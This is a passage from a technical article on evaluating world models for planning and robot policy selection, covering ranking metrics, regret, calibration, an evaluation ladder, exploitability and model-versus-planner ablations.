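In the example, this limit is 0.10, which equals the actual loss. If only the correlation r is known, Viola's simplest limit is √(K(1−r²)/2), or 0.51 here. A high correlation therefore limits the loss from the choice much less tightly than a low MMRV does.

### Results for real robots

The Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, trained Google's video generator Veo 2 further on robot data. They compared its predictions for eight policies with the results of real robots, in more than 1,600 real trials overall. They also used an image editor to add new backgrounds, toys or objects to the scenes, then rebuilt these scenes in the laboratory and tested five of the policies there. Viola lists the results:

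| Scenes | Correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| New background | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Small distracting toy | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Large distracting toy | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| New object to handle | 0.56 | 0.15 |

For familiar scenes, the MMRV limits the possible loss to about 12 percentage points, compared with 95 for the simple limit from the correlation. The predictions were weakest for new objects. All the policies did badly with them, so the differences between policies were small and hard to detect.

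The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, so they were more useful for comparing policies than for estimating how often a robot would succeed. The model also had trouble with contact, and in one clip an object appeared from nowhere. Episodes lasted only eight seconds, and people scored the videos.

Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, extended this to 30-second episodes with automatic scoring. They ran eight policies in a video model, starting from images in RoboArena, a benchmark that tests policies on real robots in many places. The 4,186 simulated episodes took about 100 GPU-hours. The scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard and a rank correlation of 0.970, which fell to 0.922 when the judge could only mark success or failure. Partial credit helped because a policy could still earn points for picking up the right object even if the model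 later made that object disappear.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the scenes to look like places such as a spacecraft or a mine, and still found a correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard. Because the leaderboard comes from RoboArena's original scenes, this correlation shows that the ranking stayed much the same after the edits. It doesn't show whether the ranking would be right in an actual mine.

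### How much a high correlation is worth

The choice of video model makes a large difference. *BWM* (2026) reports correlations for six models, each used to evaluate the same five policies on WorldArena. Cosmos had the lowest correlation (0.483) and Ctrl-World the highest (0.986), although Shang and colleagues had given Cosmos the better image quality score, 0.45 against 0.35 for Ctrl-World.

A world model's predicted success rates can have a correlation above 0.9 with the actual rates and still misrank the best policies. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a version of Wan2.2 had a correlation of 0.91 with a robot simulator across eight policies. The three best policies succeeded 79%, 82% and 85% of the time in the simulator, but the model predicted about 67%, 69% and 67%, with the best policy slightly below the other two. The paper's new model ranked all eight correctly, but the policies' success rates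 ranged from 29% to 85%, which makes them easier to rank than versions of one policy that differ by a few points.

Viola examined 51 correlations from eleven papers on evaluating robots. None was high enough to guarantee that choosing a policy for each task by the simulator's scores would come within five percentage points of the best choice. Such a guarantee has to cover the worst case, and actual losses can be much smaller. When the video model WorldGym was used to evaluate three policies on 17 tasks, the correlation was 0.785, but choosing a policy for each task by its scores lost 1.2 points on average, and using the scores to choose a single policy for all the tasks lost nothing.

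WorldGym's comparison used only ten real trials for each policy and task, which also limits these conclusions because the measured success rates could be far from the true ones. After allowing for this uncertainty, Viola found that even a simulator that exactly reproduced every measured rate could not guarantee choosing a policy within five points of the best.

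## What the cases share and what an evaluation should measure

In each of the nine cases, part of the system was accurate, but the agent's choice depended on something the accuracy score didn't measure.

| Case | What was accurate | Where the decision went wrong | What would have revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole and gridworld | The average next-state prediction | Training loss: harmless and harmful errors count alike | Error on the features that affect reward |
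| Doom | Play similar to the recordings | Optimiser: it found the model's mistakes | The gap between scores in the model and in the game |
| Taxi routes | Nearly every next turn | Data: few or no detours | Forced detours |
| MuZero | Rewards of its usual moves over short horizons | Data: few examples of moves it avoids | Planning without the policy prior |
| LeWorldModel | Predicted latent states | Planning cost: distance in latent space | Ranking true outcomes by the cost |
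| Offline agents | Everything, once they had the true dynamics | Learning algorithm: it used values it never corrected | Comparing learned and true dynamics |
| Game programs | Every tested move | Acceptance test: it used only random games | Matches against the true rules |
| Language agents | Every simulated outcome | The agent's use of the forecast | Letting a fixed rule act on the forecasts |
| Video models | The look of the clips | Data: mostly web video without recorded actions | Checking whether clips follow the actions |

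### Where a better model would help

A better model would improve decisions in six of these cases, but only if it fixed the specific errors that led to poor decisions. Lowering its average error might not fix any of them. The Doom model would have to predict correctly what follows the odd movements that made fireballs vanish. The game program needs the one rule it lacks, and the taxi transformer has to keep track of the car after a detour. The models in the gridworld, MuZero and video cases also need to improve on particular features or actions.

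In the other three cases, researchers supplied perfect predictions and the agents still chose badly. LeWorldModel's planner did slightly worse in TwoRoom, most of the language agents did not improve, and the performance of several offline agents collapsed.

### An eight-level ladder

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?*, sort existing tests by the question each one answers. This is the survey mentioned earlier for its criticism of video quality scores. Its ladder has eight levels:

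| Level | Question | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Does the output look realistic? | Image quality, human preference |
| L1 | Does it match held-out recordings? | Squared error, LPIPS |
| L2 | Does it show the right task and objects? | Ratings by a vision-language model |
| L3 | Does it obey basic physics? | Tests of contact and object permanence |
| L4 | Does a different action produce the right change? | Error after imposed actions |
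| L5 | Does it predict reward and success? | Value error, calibration |
| L6 | Does it rank policies correctly? | Correlation, MMRV |
| L7 | Does using it improve decisions? | Real return, regret |

Their main criticism is that papers use evidence that a model works for one purpose to support using it for another. For example, a paper may show that its model generates plausible video and then present the model as a simulator for choosing robot policies, without comparing the model's ranking of policies with their ranking in the real world.

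Yu and colleagues looked at roughly forty works that plausibly make claims about decisions, and counted a work at a level only if it reported a number there. The most common levels were L1 and L7. Many works reported only those two, which isn't enough to tell whether a success came from the world model, the reward model or the optimiser. Only about a dozen works tested the ranking of fixed policies. Essentially none measured how much higher a policy optimised against the model scored in the model than in the actual environment, although Ha and Schmidhuber had printed both scores side by side in 2018. The counts come from the survey's summary tables, not a full audit of each paper.

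*WorldArena 2.0* reports that benchmarks rarely test whether a policy can improve through repeated training inside a world model, and that almost all their results come from simulation.

Yu and colleagues warn that the ladder combines several scales, so a model can do well at a high level and badly at a lower one. MuZero generates no images, so it can't be scored at L0. Scores at the lower levels can also rise together without any gain in control. In the WBench tests by Meituan LongCat, scores for physical plausibility correlated strongly with video quality (0.82) but hardly at all with how well the models responded to control. A model may therefore do well at L3 largely because its video looks good.

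The survey recommends that developers declare the tasks, the type of policy, the action interface, the horizon and the intended use before testing, then report a profile of scores. For leaderboards that need a single number, it suggests gates that set a model's score to zero unless it meets minimum standards for action effects, outcome prediction and policy ranking. In an example for tabletop robots, the model must order the effects of actions correctly at least 70% of the time and pairs of policies at least 75% of the time, with a calibration error of at most 0.15.

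These gates prevent attractive video from making up for poor control, but they can also reject a useful model. Google's Veo simulator predicted success rates that were too low, but it ranked policies well in familiar scenes. A simulator whose predictions were all 20 percentage points too low would fail the calibration gate and score zero, even if it always identified the best policy. Yu and colleagues call their thresholds illustrative and recommend the profile over the single number.

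They also answer the objection that their thesis is close to a tautology, since models for decisions should obviously be tested on decisions. They reply that their claim is that visual scores can misrank models. Results for individual models in WorldArena and RoboWM-Bench support this, but the evidence doesn't yet show how often it happens.

### Scoring a single choice

Reka's *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from an AI company, reduces planning to a multiple-choice question. The world model receives the current frame and the eight frames before it, along with five action sequences. Four are variations that look alike, and one is random. The model predicts the rewards of each sequence, and a fixed rule picks the one with the highest total. Reka has already run all five in the real environment, so it can calculate

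normalised regret = (best reward − reward of the pick) / (best reward − reward of the random sequence).

In one example, a robot arm has to reach a button and press it. Only one sequence does both:

| Real reward of the pick | Normalised regret |
|---|---|
| 620 | 0 |
| 272 | 0.59 |
| 265 | 0.60 |
| 211 | 0.70 |
| 33 (random sequence) | 1 |

Reka describes a score of 1 as no better than random, meaning no better than carrying out the random sequence. Guessing among the five sequences would give an average score of 0.58 here, so a model that picks the second-best sequence does slightly worse than guessing. Reka also describes the baseline as the worst sequence in one place and the random sequence in another. These definitions would give different scores if some other sequence turned out worse than the random one.

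The benchmark covers more than 100 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots. Reka's description explains the method but gives no scores for any world model. It refers readers to a leaderboard that opened on July 28, 2026.

Repeating the test from many starting states is a better way to expose models that choose correctly by luck than using the error in predicted reward as a second score. A large error doesn't prove that a correct choice was luck, as model B in the two-action example shows.

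The earlier version of Reka's *WorldModelGym* instead had a trained policy act in the real environment while seeing only the world model's predicted frames, except for real observations at fixed intervals. The score was the share of its normal return that the policy kept. Reka fixed the policy in advance because an agent trained inside a model may learn to avoid the regions where the model is wrong, which would hide the errors. The Doom agent sought such regions out. A fixed policy can't learn to do either, but the test covers only the situations that this policy reaches. The test can also penalise a harmless change in the image if the policy is sensitive to it.

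Neither version does much to test a model under search, because a planner with five options will seldom come across a rare plan that the model badly overrates. The current version also doesn't let the agent observe the result and replan.

### Ranking and feasibility

Safety depends on whether the chosen action is allowed as well as whether it ranks highest. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether a model's errors change the value, ranking or feasibility of the candidate actions. For example, if a model correctly ranks three routes by travel time but misses a ledge on the fastest one, a robot that takes the fastest route will fall.

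Their protocol starts every candidate from the same state and evaluates it both in the world model and in an independent simulator or controlled test. It measures regret and counts dangerous candidates that the model rates as safe separately from safe ones that it rates as dangerous. Even with a perfect result, the planner may never propose a safe action, and the reference simulator may make the same mistakes as the model.

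*Towards Safe World Models* presents this as a recommendation, not an established standard, but some recent experiments already work in much the same way. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) recorded the outcomes of 50 action sequences in each of 50 robot scenes and used several models to choose among the sequences. Choosing at random would succeed 26% of the time. Choices made with LeWorldModel succeeded 23% of the time, and those made with the paper's own model succeeded 46% of the time. Every scene contained at least one successful sequence, so the test measured selection, not the ability to find a good plan.

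### Language models and key steps

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, but Rigorous Evaluations Are Needed*, argue that a language model can act without a separate policy or value network if it can propose actions and check plans. They test these abilities separately because an agent's overall success also depends on its search. Their evaluation has three tasks:

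- **Policy verification.** The model predicts the result of a given action sequence, including whether it completes the task.
- **Action proposal.** It suggests up to ten promising actions, often out of several hundred.
- **Policy planning.** It chooses actions and predicts their results until it expects to be finished. The researchers then run the plan in the real environment.

The experiments covered 31 text-based tasks, from washing clothes to forging a key, and used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old models. When the models proposed actions, their accuracy was extremely low on a few key steps, and these steps affected a task's difficulty more than its length did. A high average accuracy over all steps can hide these failures. For example, a model that always fails the same essential step of a 20-step task is right on 95% of the steps but never finishes the task.

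Yang and colleagues acknowledge a serious gap in the verification test. It includes only plans that work, so a model that predicted success for every plan could score very well. In WebShop, such a model would approve every wrong purchase. The action test compares proposals with one known solution, so it may count a different but equally good action as a mistake.

### What each measure can miss

Regret shows which errors changed the agent's choice and how much reward the agent lost as a result. Calculating it requires a reward function and the real outcomes of the options the agent didn't choose.

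The result depends on the menu, because even a useless model has little regret when all the options are about equally good. Normalising by the range of outcomes helps, but researchers do this in different ways. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) assigns a score of 1 to the average result of picking from the menu at random. On that scale, the second-best sequence in the button example would score 1.02 instead of 0.59, so the two papers' numbers aren't comparable.

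**Ranking** covers every option, so it reveals mistakes that happened not to affect the top choice, but it also counts mistakes among options that no planner would pick. In *Relational Learning as World Modeling*, normalised regret fell from 0.298 with four recorded executions to 0.208 with 16. With more executions, regret hardly changed, while the full ranking kept improving.

The formula also matters for policies. The version of MMRV used earlier for robot simulators measures the gap between two policies' real success rates when they are ranked in the wrong order. Yu and colleagues' version counts places in the ranking instead, so swapping two neighbouring policies receives the same penalty whether their real success rates differ by one percentage point or by 50.

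**Accuracy on the states that the planner visits** can reveal errors that do not appear on recorded behaviour. To test this, *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* builds four menus of 64 action sequences. Two come from the first and last rounds of the planner's search, one from recorded behaviour and one from simple patterns such as constant actions. A model that chooses well from the recorded menu but badly from the last-round menu is probably open to exploitation by the planner.

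Testing the planner's candidate plans requires a simulator or a way to carry them out. The states tested also depend on the model and the planner, so two models' errors may come from different states. A model's mistake can keep the agent away from the states that would reveal it, so recording only where the agent goes isn't enough.

**Testing predictions of imposed actions' effects** shows whether a model has learned what actions do or only which actions usually accompany which outcomes. A researcher tries several actions, resetting the environment to the same state before each, and compares the results with the model's predictions. Recordings can replace these trials only if they include the relevant actions and every factor that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. When a robot model learns from videos of people, another network often has to infer the actions, in which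 case the test evaluates that network as well as the world model.

A simpler version checks only whether the model's prediction changes by the right amount when the action changes. A model that swaps the predictions for left and right would pass, because the two predictions would still be the right distance apart. Comparing each prediction with its own outcome catches this error. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) uses a different check, searching for an alternative action that the model matches to the recorded outcome better than it matches the action actually taken. The paper found such alternatives that led to different physical outcomes when carried out.

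**Exploitability** is the return that the model predicts for a policy optimised inside it, minus the policy's real return. Measuring it requires running the policy in reality or in a trusted simulator. The Doom agent's gap was 1,893 points at a temperature of 0.10, −174 at 1.15 and −21 at 1.30. A developer who chose the temperature with the gap closest to zero would have picked 1.30, where the policy scored 339 points less in the real game than at 1.15. The gap is therefore useful only alongside the real return. The gap can also be small because a weak optimiser failed to find the model's mistakes, and the optimiser's curse produces some gap even when the choice of policy loses no real return.

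An agent can use calibrated uncertainty to decide when to rely on a prediction and when to gather more information or stop. If a model gives 10,000 moves a 99% chance of being safe and 100 turn out to be unsafe, it is perfectly calibrated on average. But if all 100 were among 200 moves near a ledge, where errors matter most, the model gave a 99% chance of safety to moves that were safe only half the time. *Towards Safe World Models* therefore recommends checking calibration separately for each type of hazard, prediction horizon and level of severity. These checks require many examples of rare events. Testing should also include the actions the planner selects.

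Prediction error can warn of problems while an agent is acting, but it also rises after harmless changes. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) changed the colours in a scene without changing its physical state. In one comparison, this raised the error of the model DINO-WM about 16 times as much as supplying the wrong action did. Total error was still higher with the wrong action, because moving scenes already had higher error than still ones. An alarm based on prediction error therefore needs a separate baseline for each kind of situation.

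### Replacing the model or the planner

Since a low return doesn't show whether the model or the planner is at fault, it helps to replace one part at a time:

1. Keep the planner and give it true outcomes instead of predictions. If the choices hardly improve, look for a fault in the search, the planning cost, the learning algorithm or the agent's use of forecasts.
2. Keep the model and its scoring rule, and search every option, or use a short menu where nothing can be overlooked. If the choices improve, the original search was too weak. If they get worse, the stronger search has probably found plans that the model or the scoring rule overrates.
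3. Keep the predictions and change how the planner scores them. If the choices improve, the original cost was misleading.

The first step can change the planner's selection almost completely. Min and colleagues scored LeWorldModel's candidate sequences by predicted outcomes and then by true outcomes. The two lists of the best 30 shared an average of 2.6 to 4.1 sequences, depending on the task, compared with 3 expected by chance. But the selection based on true outcomes was not always good, because the cost itself was uninformative on Cube.

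The combined effect of these replacements can differ from the sum of their separate effects. In You and colleagues' results for LeWorldModel's most distant Cube goals, perfect predictions alone added 7 percentage points to the success rate and the path cost alone added 19, but together they added 43. The predictor accounts for 7 points if it is replaced first and 24 if it is replaced second, so even exact figures would not give a single correct share of the failure to assign to the model. With 100 trials for each combination, the success rates are uncertain by up to about 10 points either way.

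Replacing the model's predictions with true outcomes is easy in a simulator but hard on a physical robot. For robots, Yu and colleagues suggest a smaller set of tests: trying different actions from matched starting positions in a few tasks, comparing three to five policies of clearly different strength, and carrying out the plans that the model scores highest. They concede that these tests give much weaker evidence than a full evaluation. A model may rank a good policy above a bad one but still fail to rank two good policies correctly.

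### Unknown tasks and the cost of testing

Decision measures require a task, but developers often want a general model for tasks that nobody has chosen yet. A model selected for one task could fail at another, as in the gridworld of Wang and colleagues.

Prediction error partly shares this problem, because it also gives some features more weight than others. Squared error on images, for instance, weights features by how many pixels they cover and how bright those pixels are, and there is no reason to expect these weights to suit future tasks.

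Researchers can better evaluate a general model by testing it on many different tasks and keeping some hidden until the end, as Yu and colleagues recommend. They can also impose a wide range of actions and check features that many tasks share, such as object positions and contact. Fewer inaccurate models can pass as the tasks become more varied, so decision tests and broad tests of accuracy should increasingly agree for a truly general agent.

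The strongest practical argument for using prediction error is that it is easy to measure. It needs only recordings, requires no reward and provides a measurement at every step. Success rates require far more data. A researcher needs about 1,600 independent episodes per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 55%. At one minute per episode, that is more than a day of continuous robot time per model. Lower prediction error was also associated with better plans in several experiments, including some with LeWorldModel on PushT. Prediction error is a reasonable way to find faults and discard broken models, as long as developers check that it predicts success in their own setting.

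Prediction error needs extra care in latent models because its scale depends on the latent space each model learns. When Min and colleagues removed the part of LeWorldModel's training that keeps latent states spread out, prediction error fell about ten-thousandfold, but success fell on every task.

Once researchers have recorded the outcomes for a fixed menu of plans, they can test a new world model's choices with computation alone, just as they can test its prediction error. The 2,500 robot outcomes in *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models*, for example, don't depend on which model makes the choice, so researchers can reuse them for every new model. They still have to add new candidates from time to time, because a better planner will find plans that the old menu doesn't contain.
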